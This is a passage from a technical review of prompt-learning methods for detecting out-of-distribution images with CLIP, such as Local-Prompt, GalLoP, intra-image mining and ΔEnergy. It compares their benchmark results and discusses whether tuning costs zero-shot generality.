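A detector that scores images with GL-MCM compares each class text with the whole photograph and with each of its 196 patches. A text that matches photographs of dogs well may match an ear or a paw poorly, because CLIP's pre-training aligned texts only with whole images. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *GalLoP*. With hand-written prompts, CLIP's global feature classified 66.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its patch features alone classified only 12.5% correctly. Training a CoOp prompt on the patches raised their accuracy to 41.2%. Combining that prompt with an ordinary CoOp prompt improved out-of-distribution detection, lowering FPR95 from 39.1% to 33.7%, but reduced classification accuracy by almost two points.

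Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) add a second reason for treating patches separately in *Local-Prompt*. An unfamiliar object can look like a known one overall and differ only in a small region. In one of their examples, a photographed icebreaker resembles ImageNet's "ocean liner" except for the machinery on its deck. The global feature blends the deck with the rest of the ship, so the machinery may hardly affect it. A prompt trained on patches could respond to the deck alone.

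### How Local-Prompt trains its texts

Local-Prompt uses a fixed, hand-written prompt, "a photo of a {class}", for the whole image. It trains one local prompt for each class, plus 300 local negative prompts that belong to no class. If each prompt has its own 16 context vectors, training adjusts about 10.6 million parameters, compared with 8,192 for LoCoOp.

Like ID-like, Local-Prompt gets its outliers from crops, but it takes only 24 random crops of each photograph and trains on their patches instead of their global features. For a photograph of a dog, the eight crops that best match the frozen text "a photo of a dog" become training images for "dog", and the one that matches it worst becomes an outlier.

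Let ℓ_m be the local text embedding of class m and n_j the embedding of negative prompt j. For a crop x and a text embedding g, let E_k(x, g) be the sum of the k largest values of exp(sim(f_i, g)/τ) among the crop's patches. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log\frac{E_k(x,\ell_y)}{A+B}}_{\text{ID crops}}+5\,\underbrace{\Bigl(-\log\frac{B}{A+B}\Bigr)}_{\text{outlier crop}}+0.5\,\underbrace{\overline{\text{sim}}(n_i,n_j)}_{\text{negative texts}},$$

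$$A=\sum_{m=1}^{M}E_k(x,\ell_m),\qquad B=\sum_{j=1}^{300}E_k(x,n_j).$$

The positive loss raises the match between a dog crop and the local "dog" text, while the negative loss raises the match between the outlier crop and the negative texts. The diversity loss is the one ID-like applies to its outlier texts.

Training uses k = 50, so each text is compared only with the quarter of the patches that match it best. The comparison with "dog" therefore leaves out much of the grass around a dog. If the grass matches "lawn mower", the comparison with "lawn mower" still includes it, and the loss pushes that text away from the grass.

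The temperature is 1, which limits how far the negative loss can fall. If all 1,300 texts match the outlier equally well, the negative texts account for 23% of the total. Raising their similarities by 0.2 over the class texts, a large change for CLIP, would increase their share only to 27%. The push towards the negative texts therefore barely weakens during training, as in forced prompt learning.

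### Averaging the best patches

GL-MCM's local term depends on a single patch, and one misleading patch can get an unfamiliar image accepted. Zeng and colleagues average the k best patches instead and include the negative texts in the denominator:

$$S_{\text{R}}(x)=S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{top }k}\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\ell_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{m'}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\ell_{m'})/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,n_j)/\tau)}.$$

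The MCM part uses the frozen global texts. Suppose the list contains "dog" and "cat", there is one negative text, and each image has five patches. The table gives each patch's highest class probability for a dog on a lawn and for an empty room with a fluffy cushion:

| | Dog on a lawn | Room with a cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Best patch | 0.370 | 0.372 |
| Second | 0.364 | 0.330 |
| Third | 0.351 | 0.328 |
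| Fourth | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Fifth | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Local term with the single maximum | 0.370 | 0.372 |
| Local term with k = 2 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| Average of all five | 0.346 | 0.335 |

With GL-MCM's single maximum, the cushion scores higher than the dog. With k = 2, the dog scores 0.016 higher than the cushion because it covers several patches. Averaging all five patches reduces this gap to 0.011 because the lawn then counts as much as the dog. Any averaging would lower the score of a dog small enough to fit in one patch. On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues use k = 10 at test time.

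Chen and colleagues describe this as averaging the k most similar regions. Their formula as written, however, ranks pairs of a patch and a class, so one patch of fur could fill several of the ten places by matching several dog breeds.

The averaging helps even without training. Chen and colleagues applied the regional score to zero-shot CLIP, leaving out the negative texts. They got an FPR95 of 33.57% and an AUROC of 91.35%, compared with 35.47% and 90.83% for GL-MCM.

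### Local-Prompt's results with 4, 8 and 16 images

On the standard ImageNet benchmark, Zeng and colleagues report the following averages. They took CoOp's results, and LoCoOp's at 16 images, from earlier work:

| Method | 4 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | 8 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | 16 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 33.82 / 90.98 | 31.80 / 91.47 | 30.67 / 91.82 |
| LoCoOp | 31.46 / 92.68 | 28.20 / 93.27 | 28.66 / 93.52 |
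| Local-Prompt | 27.66 / 93.53 | 27.27 / 93.56 | 28.27 / 93.58 |
| Local-Prompt with LoCoOp's global prompts | 26.29 / 94.03 | – | 24.52 / 94.48 |

Local-Prompt never trains its global texts, so a user can replace them with better ones at test time. The last row shows the results with LoCoOp's prompts. This combination produces the paper's headline improvement of 5.17 points with four images per class. Local-Prompt alone improves on LoCoOp by 3.80 points.

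With 16 images per class, Local-Prompt alone performs about as well as LoCoOp overall. It accepts far fewer iNaturalist images (8.71% against 16.05%) but more Textures images (47.93% against 42.28%). Combining the two reduces the share of Textures images accepted to 34.50%, lower than with either method alone, so the errors from the trained global and local texts seem to differ.

Local-Prompt is the only method that does not benefit from more than four images per class. Its average FPR95 goes from 27.66% with four images to 28.27% with 16, and rises by more than three points on both SUN and Places. The average is best treated as essentially unchanged, since the four-image model in the paper's ablations scores 28.77%, even higher than the 16-image result.

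Combining Local-Prompt with LoCoOp's prompts lowers its FPR95 by 1.37 points with four images per class and by 3.75 points with sixteen, so the extra images seem to help the global texts more than the local ones.

Zeng and colleagues also report gains over LoCoOp in ID accuracy, on near-OOD images and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### What the crops and negative texts contribute

The ablations use four images per class:

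| Version | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.77 | 93.48 |
| Positive loss only | 30.85 | 92.90 |
| Positive and negative loss | 29.27 | 93.27 |
| No augmentation | 28.97 | 93.31 |
| Cutout instead of crops | 33.21 | 92.52 |
| Gaussian noise instead of crops | 30.76 | 92.96 |
| Eight outlier crops instead of one | 30.04 | 93.12 |
| 100 negative prompts | 28.82 | 93.30 |
| 200 negative prompts | 28.52 | 93.33 |

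The positive loss alone beats four-image LoCoOp on both measures. It uses no outliers, so local texts and the regional score account for much of the improvement. The negative loss lowers FPR95 by another 1.6 points, and the diversity loss lowers it by a further half a point.

Random crops are hardly better than no augmentation (28.77% against 28.97%). This 0.2-point difference is too small to support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that cropping helps the prompts learn about outliers. Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and added noise both make detection worse. Using eight outlier crops also makes it worse, possibly because more of them then show part of the labelled object.

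The number of negative prompts also matters little. AUROC rises slightly with more prompts, but FPR95 is best with 200, so Zeng and colleagues' statement that performance rises with the number holds only for AUROC.

A more direct measurement supports using the local texts. Zeng and colleagues averaged the ten highest similarities between an image's patches and the class texts. Local training raised this average from 0.297 to 0.312 for ID images and lowered it from 0.280 to 0.273 for OOD images, which more than doubled the gap.

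The evidence that Local-Prompt picks up small differences between similar objects is weaker. In the paper's pictures of a pirate ship, the negative texts match the sky, the sea and the beach. LoCoOp already uses these kinds of background, and matching them wouldn't help the detector recognise an icebreaker by its deck. The icebreaker photograph also contains an iceberg, so the detector may have rejected it because of the scenery.

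### GalLoP: training both kinds of prompt together

Lafon and colleagues designed GalLoP mainly to improve classification, and it trains on no outliers. It learns four global and four local prompts, each with four context vectors placed before the class name. For the local prompts, it measures the similarity between an image and a class text g as

$$\text{sim}_k(x,g)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}\text{sim}(Wf_i,g).$$

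W is a 512 by 512 matrix that transforms the patch features. It starts as the identity, so training begins with CLIP's own features and adjusts them to match the class texts better. The four local prompts use k = 10, 20, 30 and 40 because objects differ in size. For example, a flower in a meadow may fill only ten patches and a castle forty.

Global prompts trained on the same images with the same loss would end up identical. GalLoP therefore uses "prompt dropout", which trains only one of its four global prompts, chosen at random, on each image. Without dropout, six global prompts classified images less accurately than one.

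The loss is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy losses for all the prompts in use. At test time, GalLoP averages the similarities over the four prompts of each kind and applies GL-MCM. The local part of the detection score is therefore a single maximum, even though training averages many patches.

With 16 images per class, the parts performed as follows on ImageNet:

| Version | ID accuracy (%) | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
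|---|---|---|---|
| Global prompts only | 72.0 | 37.0 | 91.7 |
| Local prompts only | 70.9 | 36.0 | 90.1 |
| Both | 75.1 | 27.3 | 93.2 |

The two kinds of prompt perform about equally well alone, and combining them lowers FPR95 by almost nine points. GalLoP's FPR95 is 1.4 points lower than LoCoOp's published result using the same detection score, although its AUROC is slightly worse (93.2% against 93.5%). A method that doesn't use outliers can therefore come close to the detection performance of one that relies on them, while classifying considerably better.

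The matrix W raises the accuracy of the local prompts by about ten points when they are used alone with k = 10, but it may make refusal worse. In *Local-Global Prompt Learning via Sparse Optimal Transport*, Kizaroğlu, Küçüktaş and colleagues (2026) trained a similar method, SOT-GLP, with and without such a matrix. SOT-GLP picks ten patches for each class and divides them evenly among four local prompts, so one prompt might specialise in a head and another in a tail.

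Removing the matrix lowered SOT-GLP's FPR95 from 28.1% to 23.8% and raised its AUROC from 93.2% to 94.2%. Most of the improvement came from SUN and Places, where FPR95 fell by seven and eight points. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, though average accuracy over 11 datasets fell by 0.9. Kizaroğlu and colleagues explain that the matrix adapts the features to the known classes, which makes unfamiliar images harder to separate. This is plausible because the matrix also transforms the patches of unfamiliar images and may move them towards the class texts. Lafon and colleagues tested the matrix only for its effect on accuracy, so GalLoP might also detect unfamiliar images better without it.

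### Intra-image mining: outliers without crops

Local-Prompt runs the image encoder on every crop. Chen and colleagues avoid this with intra-image mining (IIM), which takes its examples from the patches of the original image and needs only one encoder pass. IIM ranks the patches by their similarity to the local text of the correct class. The top 50 train that text, the next 50 serve as outliers, and the remaining 96 are not used as outliers.

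Chen and colleagues choose the middle group because they want outliers close to the known class, as Bai and colleagues did with ID-like. The negative texts would learn little from distant background. The losses and their weights are almost the same as Local-Prompt's, and the method again uses 300 negative prompts. The diversity loss also covers the class texts.

The fixed cutoffs are a weakness because objects fill different amounts of an image. If a dog fills 120 patches, all 50 patches treated as outliers show the dog. If it fills 20, then 30 of the patches used to train "dog" show something else, so "dog" absorbs scenery, which LoCoOp was meant to prevent.

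The outliers help in the ablation, which uses four images per class and half of ImageNet's classes. Adding negative prompts without training them on outliers lowered FPR95 only from 30.17% to 30.02%. Training them on the middle patches lowered it to 28.33%, and adding the diversity loss lowered it to 27.81%.

IIM also trains much faster than Local-Prompt. In this setting, IIM took 26 minutes, while Local-Prompt took 58 minutes with its usual batch size and number of epochs, and 275 minutes with IIM's settings. LoCoOp took 19 minutes.

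### Matching in both directions

Chen and colleagues score images with symmetric maximum concept matching (S-MCM), which adds a third part to the regional score. The regional score's softmax compares one patch with all the texts. The new part compares one class text with all the patches:

$$S_{\text{t2i}}(x)=\frac{196}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{top }k}\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\ell_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{i'=1}^{196}\exp(\text{sim}(f_{i'},\ell_m)/\tau)}.$$

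The factor 196/M brings the new part to about the same size as the regional part. Both use k = 50.

Suppose five patches have similarities of 0.32, 0.30, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 to "dog". The two highest shares average 0.217. If all five similarities were equal, every share would be 0.200, whether the patches matched "dog" well or badly. The new part is therefore higher for images in which some regions match a class much better than others do.

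This should help to reject close-ups of surfaces, which look much the same everywhere, but it could also penalise a photograph in which a dog fills the whole frame. On Textures, with 16 images per class, IIM has an FPR95 of 33.82% and Local-Prompt has 47.93%. This fits the expected benefit, although other differences between the methods could contribute.

The overall results on ImageNet are 23.17% FPR95 and 94.74% AUROC with four images per class, and 21.37% and 95.27% with sixteen. Chen and colleagues emphasise a lead of 6.90 points over Local-Prompt with sixteen images per class, but the lead is only about three points when Local-Prompt uses LoCoOp's global prompts.

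Most of the improvement comes from the score. Chen and colleagues applied five scores to the same IIM framework with 16 images per class:

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 32.9 | 92.1 |
| Regional, without negative texts | 26.8 | 93.6 |
| Regional | 25.1 | 94.4 |
| S-MCM, without negative texts | 22.0 | 94.7 |
| S-MCM | 21.4 | 95.3 |

With GL-MCM, IIM does worse than LoCoOp, which has an FPR95 of 28.66%. With the regional score, IIM beats Local-Prompt by about three points, which is a fairer estimate of what IIM's training adds. The comparison is still inexact because the two methods average different numbers of patches at test time.

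### The easy and hard halves of ImageNet

Chen and colleagues also introduced two benchmarks to study how the variety of the listed classes affects detection. ImageNet-500-Easy lists the first 500 ImageNet classes, which are mainly animals and other natural categories. ImageNet-500-Hard lists the other 500, which are mostly man-made objects. Both use the four standard OOD collections. The few-shot results below use 16 images per class:

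| Method | Easy: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Hard: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 14.70 / 96.79 | 49.18 / 88.61 |
| Zero-shot, regional score | 12.10 / 96.98 | 39.10 / 90.04 |
| LoCoOp | 7.37 / 98.14 | 38.42 / 91.30 |
| Local-Prompt | 6.99 / 98.13 | 36.19 / 91.62 |
| IIM with S-MCM | 5.44 / 98.65 | 26.30 / 93.78 |

On the hard half, LoCoOp with sixteen images per class is less than one point below the zero-shot regional score. IIM does much better, and its results again depend heavily on the score. With four images per class, removing the text-to-image part raised IIM's FPR95 from 27.8% to 34.0%.

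Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to the class texts. In the hard half, the texts are more similar to one another, so an ID image's best match stands out less.

Mislabelled test images may add to the difference. Bai and colleagues found that many SUN photographs show ImageNet classes, and in pictures of rooms and streets these are probably mostly man-made objects. Such photographs are OOD with the easy list, but with the hard list the benchmark counts a detector as wrong when it recognises the objects correctly. Mislabelling can't explain the whole difference, because zero-shot MCM also accepts twice as many of iNaturalist's plant photographs with the hard list (30.48% against 14.85%).

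The hard half is even harder than the full list of 1,000 classes, for which zero-shot MCM has an FPR95 of 42.74%. This may be partly because FPR95 is measured at the threshold where 95% of ID images pass. On the full list, the detector rejects 5% of all ID images, and if nearly all of these show man-made objects, it rejects almost 10% of that half. When the list contains only the hard half, the threshold has to be lower for 95% of those images to pass, so more OOD images pass too.

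## Whether tuning costs zero-shot generality

Miyai et al. and Zeng et al. warn that fine-tuning the whole of CLIP may damage its generality. Prompt learning seems to avoid this because it leaves both encoders frozen. But *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning* (2025) reports that models tuned with negative prompts often generalise less well to unseen classes and styles.

The two views are compatible. Tuning a prompt leaves the image features unchanged, but it changes the class texts the detector compares them with, so it can change the detector's decision. Suppose a photograph of a plant that belongs to none of the listed classes has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19 to three class texts, which gives an MCM score of 0.336. If training raises only the first similarity, to 0.24, the score becomes 0.345. With a threshold of 0.340, the detector would reject the plant before tuning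 and accept it afterwards. Going back to the hand-written prompt would restore the original decision.

"Generality" can mean at least four things here:

- accuracy on the classes used in training
- recognition of classes absent from training
- refusal of kinds of OOD image that the tuning did not prepare for
- behaviour under covariate shift, when listed classes appear in a new style

Tuning can improve one of these and harm another, so the evidence for each has to stand on its own.

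### Accuracy on the known classes

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-1K with ViT-B/16. Zero-shot CLIP scores 67.0% in the runs by Miyai and colleagues and 66.7% in those by Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Figures from | 1 image per class (%) | 16 images per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | Miyai and colleagues | 66.23 | 72.10 |
| LoCoOp | Miyai and colleagues | 66.88 | 71.70 |
| CoOp, NegPrompt and LSN | Yu and colleagues | 68.83 | 71.93 |
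| LoCoOp | Yu and colleagues | 69.03 | 71.43 |
| SCT | Yu and colleagues | 68.80 | 71.77 |
| ID-like | Yu and colleagues | 68.90 | 71.04 |
| FA | Lu and colleagues | – | 71.02 |
| LoCoOp | Zeng and colleagues | – | 71.86 |
| Local-Prompt | Zeng and colleagues | – | 74.24 |
| GalLoP | Lafon and colleagues | – | 75.1 |

With 16 images per class, every method classifies the known classes four to eight points better than zero-shot CLIP. NegPrompt and LSN share a row with CoOp because they classify with CoOp's prompt.

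With one image per class, Miyai and colleagues found that tuning caused a small loss for both CoOp and LoCoOp, while Yu and colleagues found a gain of about two points. Miyai and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and Yu and colleagues for 25, so overfitting to the single image per class could explain the difference. The choice of images could also explain it.

Tuning also improves accuracy when there are fewer classes. In Yu and colleagues' 16-shot runs, LoCoOp raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100.

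### What the outlier loss costs

With 16 training images per class, LoCoOp is less accurate than CoOp on ImageNet's validation set, by 0.4 points in its own paper and 0.5 in Yu and colleagues' runs. Miyai and colleagues suggest that LoCoOp has lost some useful clues. For example, grass can help to identify a dog, so a prompt that ignores grass may miss a few dogs that CoOp would recognise.

Their hypothesis is plausible because the background carries information about the class. But LoCoOp also treats some pieces of the object as background, and losing the match between a dog's fur and its class would also lower accuracy. SCT reduces the influence of doubtful patches and recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy that LoCoOp loses in Yu and colleagues' runs. That fits the second explanation, although SCT also weakens the outlier term as a whole. Zeng and colleagues mention a third possibility,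 that too much emphasis on separating outliers brings the known classes closer together.

One could tell these explanations apart by looking at the photographs that CoOp classifies correctly and LoCoOp doesn't. If LoCoOp gets them wrong because it no longer uses the background, these photographs should mostly show objects in their usual surroundings, and painting the background grey should remove CoOp's advantage.

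With one image per class, LoCoOp is slightly more accurate than CoOp in both groups' runs. Miyai and colleagues explain that CoOp has too few training examples, whereas LoCoOp also learns from the many background patches in each photograph. The outlier loss may therefore reduce overfitting in general when data are scarce, and may lower accuracy relative to CoOp only once CoOp has enough images to learn useful background cues.

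### Local-Prompt's higher accuracy

Local-Prompt leads LoCoOp by 1.02 points with four images per class (70.52% against 69.50%) and by 2.38 with sixteen. Zeng and colleagues conclude that regional training separates outliers and known classes at the same time. The comparison isn't like for like, because the two methods choose the class differently. LoCoOp picks the class text most similar to the global feature. Local-Prompt multiplies two numbers for each class:

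$$\text{sim}(f,g_m)\times\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{top }k}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\ell_m)/\tau).$$

The first is the similarity of the global feature to the hand-written class text. The second averages the best matches between the image's patches and the local text. Suppose a photograph has a global similarity of 0.30 to "ocean liner" and 0.29 to "container ship", and its best patches have similarities of 0.28 and 0.32 to the two local texts. At temperature 1, the products are 0.397 and 0.399, so Local-Prompt predicts "container ship", while the global feature alone would give "ocean liner".

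Without the local factor, Local-Prompt would classify exactly like zero-shot CLIP, at about 67%, so its seven-point gain comes entirely from the local texts. The zero-shot classifier remains available unchanged. GalLoP also classifies with local and global prompts together and has the highest accuracy in the table, so patches seem to contain information about the class that a single global prompt leaves unused.

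### Classes absent from training

With zero-shot CLIP, a user can add a class by typing its name. After tuning on dogs and cats, the user might want to add "rabbit" without collecting photographs. With CoOp, LoCoOp, SCT and NegPrompt, the user can put the context shared across classes in front of the new name, but LSN has no negative context for "rabbit".

Being able to form the new prompt doesn't mean that it works. The CoCoOp paper tested this in 2022 on 11 datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained on 16 images per class from half of each dataset's classes, then measured accuracy separately on each half:

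| Method | Classes used in training (%) | Classes absent from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 |

CoOp scored 13 points higher than the hand-written prompt on the classes it had seen and 11 points lower on new classes. This is the clearest evidence that a learned prompt can narrow CLIP's abilities even when the encoders stay frozen. CoCoOp, which adapts the prompt to each image, avoided most of the loss but still did worse than the hand-written prompt on new classes.

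The drop in accuracy differs greatly between datasets. On ImageNet, CoOp's accuracy on the new classes was 67.88%, practically the same as zero-shot CLIP's 68.14%. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, CoOp reached only 54.74%, compared with CLIP's 64.05%. A context trained on 500 varied ImageNet classes has to suit many kinds of object, whereas one trained on five kinds of land use can specialise. The drop may therefore be small for the ImageNet detectors in this field and much larger for a user with a short, specialised list of classes.

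These tests measure only classification. A detector must also accept images of a newly added class and reject similar images outside it, such as accepting rabbits but rejecting hares when "rabbit" is added. Li, Pang and colleagues tested this by training NegPrompt on a tenth of ImageNet's classes, then attaching the learned positive and negative contexts to new class names. They report that NegPrompt kept its lead over other prompt-learning methods on hard OOD images, so its negative contexts can capture something that isn't specific to the training classes. This is weaker evidence that tuning preserves generality than a lead over hand-written prompts would be, because the other tuned prompts may also have lost generality.

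*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning* addresses the loss of generality during training. Its method transforms the text encoder's output embeddings, rather than learning new input vectors, and places positive and negative texts in separate regions. A small network adjusts the transformation to each image, much as CoCoOp adjusts its prompt, and another term in the training objective limits how much pre-trained knowledge the model forgets. The paper reports that the method lowers FPR95 by about five points when the ID classes are absent from training. This suggests that the loss of generality depends on how the model is tuned and isn't an unavoidable result of improving OOD detection.

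### Plant photographs and the one-shot regression

On the standard benchmark, LoCoOp with one image per class beats zero-shot GL-MCM on average, but only because its FPR95 is about five points lower on SUN and Places and eight points lower on Textures. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 is much higher (24.61% against 15.18%), so zero-shot GL-MCM would be the better choice for a user whose unfamiliar images are mostly plants.

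More training images gradually remove this loss:

| Images per class | LoCoOp with GL-MCM: iNaturalist FPR95 (%) | CoOp with GL-MCM (%) | LoCoOp with MCM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 15.18 | 15.18 | 30.94 |
| 1 | 24.61 | 21.30 | 38.49 |
| 2 | 23.39 | 21.17 | 35.38 |
| 4 | 18.49 | 18.95 | 29.45 |
| 8 | 16.34 | 15.23 | 27.12 |
| 16 | 16.05 | 14.60 | 23.06 |

With GL-MCM, LoCoOp never gets below the zero-shot FPR95, even with 16 images per class, though its AUROC eventually rises slightly above the zero-shot value (96.86% against 96.71%). With MCM, LoCoOp needs four images per class to beat the zero-shot detector.

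The worse performance with one image is unlikely to be due to random variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 28.81% for one-shot LoCoOp, with a standard deviation of 2.78 points, against 15.16% for zero-shot GL-MCM. Their 16-shot result was 17.58%, with a standard deviation of 2.22 points, so that smaller difference could be noise. SCT also has a higher FPR95 than zero-shot GL-MCM with one image (19.16%) but a lower one with sixteen (13.94%). The two methods that use negative prompts for each class did worse in Yu and colleagues' one-shot runs, with 59.28% for LSN and 65.03% for NegPrompt. ID-like was the exception and did better than zero-shot GL-MCM, at 12.07%, perhaps because its crops turn one photograph into many training images.

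The drop on iNaturalist's plant images is surprising. LoCoOp trains on the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, and leaves and grass must be among the most common, so one might expect it to improve most on iNaturalist. CoOp, which has no outlier loss, also gets worse with one image per class, which suggests that the loss isn't the main cause. One photograph per class may be too little to learn a context that works as well as "a photo of a" on images unlike the training set.

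The loss from tuning also depends on the image encoder. With ResNet-50, zero-shot GL-MCM has an FPR95 of 37.20% on iNaturalist, and LoCoOp with 16 images per class lowers it to 22.81%. The vision transformer's patch features already separate plants from ImageNet's objects so well that training can improve the separation only slightly but can worsen it considerably.

### Short lists of similar classes

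Zeng and colleagues tested near-OOD images with two small sets of ImageNet classes. One has ten classes, including container ship, sports car, Siamese cat and sorrel horse. The other has twenty, including schooner, canoe, moped, grey wolf and zebra. Each set serves once as the ID list and once as the source of OOD images. The few-shot methods use 16 images per class:

| Method | 10 classes listed, 20 OOD: FPR95 (%) | 20 listed, 10 OOD: FPR95 (%) | Average (%) |
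|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot MCM | 5.00 | 12.51 | 8.75 |
| Zero-shot GL-MCM | 10.10 | 9.00 | 9.55 |
| LoCoOp | 11.20 | 12.00 | 11.60 |
| Local-Prompt | 3.90 | 6.20 | 5.05 |

On average, LoCoOp does worse than either zero-shot detector. The entire drop relative to MCM comes from the ten-class list. Training on backgrounds may help little here, because the detector has to tell a schooner from a container ship and both sail on water. But that doesn't explain why the result gets worse.

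Zeng and colleagues blame the reliance on global prompts, which they say can confuse similar classes. But zero-shot MCM uses only global prompts, and with ten classes listed it accepts fewer than half as many OOD images as LoCoOp. The problem therefore seems to come from training the global prompts rather than using them. Local-Prompt's score still includes the hand-written global prompts, so the zero-shot judgement still affects the result. Its regional score may also contribute, and applying that score to zero-shot CLIP on the same two class lists would show how much.

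These lists are so small that a few photographs can affect the results. If the test uses ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, the ten-class list has 500 ID photographs, and the 25 lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold. LoCoOp would then accept 112 of the 1,000 OOD photographs and MCM would accept 50. MCM also has the higher AUROC, but the gap is smaller, at 98.71% against 97.49% for LoCoOp.

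### Two very different results for LoCoOp

Yu and colleagues used the same pair of lists to compare LoCoOp with SCT and got much worse results:

| ID list and OOD classes | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | SCT: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 listed, 20 OOD | 28.20 / 92.75 | 25.10 / 94.33 |
| 20 listed, 10 OOD | 34.40 / 92.34 | 25.00 / 94.95 |
| 10 listed, 100 OOD | 30.08 / 93.00 | 26.64 / 93.90 |
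| 100 listed, 10 OOD | 61.40 / 81.97 | 57.80 / 82.60 |

With ten listed classes and twenty unlisted ones, LoCoOp's FPR95 is 28.20% here but 11.20% in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Neither paper explains the gap. A few photographs near the threshold can't account for all of it, because AUROC also differs by almost five points.

The number of training images is one possible cause. Zeng and colleagues used 16 per class, but Yu and colleagues don't state the number for this test. The choice of score is another possible cause. Switching from MCM to GL-MCM doubles the zero-shot FPR95 on this pair, but that adds only about five points, and Yu and colleagues' gap is 17 points.

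LoCoOp's rank cutoff, K, raises a further doubt. Yu and colleagues state that they used K = 200 in all experiments. If they did so here, with only ten classes, LoCoOp would have no surrogate outliers and would be the same as CoOp. SCT would differ from CoOp only by giving less weight to images it already classifies confidently. Miyai and colleagues advise choosing K based on how many similar classes the list contains, so Yu and colleagues may have used a smaller value without reporting it. Publishing K, the score and the number of images for this test would probably resolve the doubt.

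Yu and colleagues conclude that SCT discriminates strongly between similar classes. It does so better than LoCoOp in all four of their tests, but they report no zero-shot result. Zero-shot MCM accepted 5.00% of the OOD images on the first pair in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, about a fifth of SCT's 25.10%. If the two sets of results are at all comparable, SCT removes only a small part of the damage done by tuning.

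### A list of 100 classes

Zeng and colleagues also tested the 100-class subset of ImageNet that Ming and colleagues had introduced with MCM. They trained LoCoOp themselves on four images per class, and its average FPR95 was nine points worse than the zero-shot result:

| OOD set | Zero-shot MCM: FPR95 (%) | LoCoOp (%) | Local-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 18.13 | 44.94 | 6.99 |
| SUN | 36.45 | 30.70 | 24.34 |
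| Places | 34.52 | 34.31 | 26.04 |
| Textures | 41.22 | 55.92 | 36.32 |
| Average | 32.58 | 41.47 | 23.42 |

LoCoOp still helps on SUN and does no harm on Places; its losses are on plants and textures. This fits a method that learns from background scenery but not from other kinds of unfamiliar image. On the full ImageNet list, though, LoCoOp improved on zero-shot CLIP for Textures, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

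The LoCoOp paper reports a far better result on a 100-class subset, with an average FPR95 of 10.77% using 16 images per class and GL-MCM. The extra images can hardly explain the 30-point difference, because going from four to sixteen images on the full class list lowers LoCoOp's FPR95 by only one point. The two groups may have used different sets of classes. In Miyai and colleagues' test, plain CoOp reached 13.82% and every method did well on SUN, so their subset looks much easier. They give no zero-shot figure for it, so it is unclear whether tuning helped.

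A cutoff of K = 200 would select no patches on a list of 100 classes, yet Miyai and colleagues report clearly different results for LoCoOp and CoOp. They presumably used a smaller K, although they give 200 for all experiments. If Zeng and colleagues trained LoCoOp with the published K, they would in effect have tested CoOp. Their result would still show that tuning a prompt can harm refusal, but it would reveal little about background patches.

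### ΔEnergy: a score for known classes in new styles

When a car model is among the listed classes, the system should accept a pencil drawing of it as in-distribution and also identify the model correctly. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve both abilities at once in *△Energy*, using a new detection score and a training loss based on it.

The energy of an image is the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated similarities to all class texts. ΔEnergy measures how much the energy changes when the detector sets the best similarities to zero, one at a time. If one or two classes contribute most of the sum, as they usually do for a known object, removing them changes the energy a lot. Zhu and colleagues use the two best classes and a temperature of 0.01, which gives

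$$\Delta E(x)=\log Z-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\log\bigl(Z-e^{s_{(j)}/\tau}+1\bigr),\qquad Z=\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{s_m/\tau},$$

where s_m is the similarity to class m and s_(j) is the j-th largest similarity.

At this temperature a similarity of 0.20 contributes about 485 million to Z, so the added 1 hardly matters. The score is then almost the same as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log(1-p_{(1)})+\log(1-p_{(2)})\bigr],$$

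where p_(1) and p_(2) are the two largest softmax probabilities. A terrier with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 for two similar breeds scores 0.65. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05 and the rest scattered over many classes scores 0.37. The largest softmax probability can't distinguish these two images, but ΔEnergy prefers the terrier.

If the score used only the best class, it would be −log(1 − p_(1)), which ranks images in the same order as the largest probability, so FPR95 and AUROC would hardly change. Any advantage over a plain softmax score at the same temperature has to come from the second class.

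Zhu and colleagues prove that ΔEnergy has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if the largest similarity is at most τ ln 2. At their temperature of 0.01, that limit is 0.007, far below the similarities of 0.2 to 0.3 typical of CLIP. The theorem also compares the two scores at the same numerical threshold, not at thresholds that accept the same share of ID images. The evidence for ΔEnergy's advantage over MCM therefore comes from the experiments.

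### Training with half of the image feature

The training loss uses the same idea with a mask. For each training image, Zhu and colleagues multiply the image feature by the best-matching text embedding, number by number. The sum of the 512 products is the similarity. They keep the 40% to 60% of the image feature's numbers that have the largest products and set the rest to zero.

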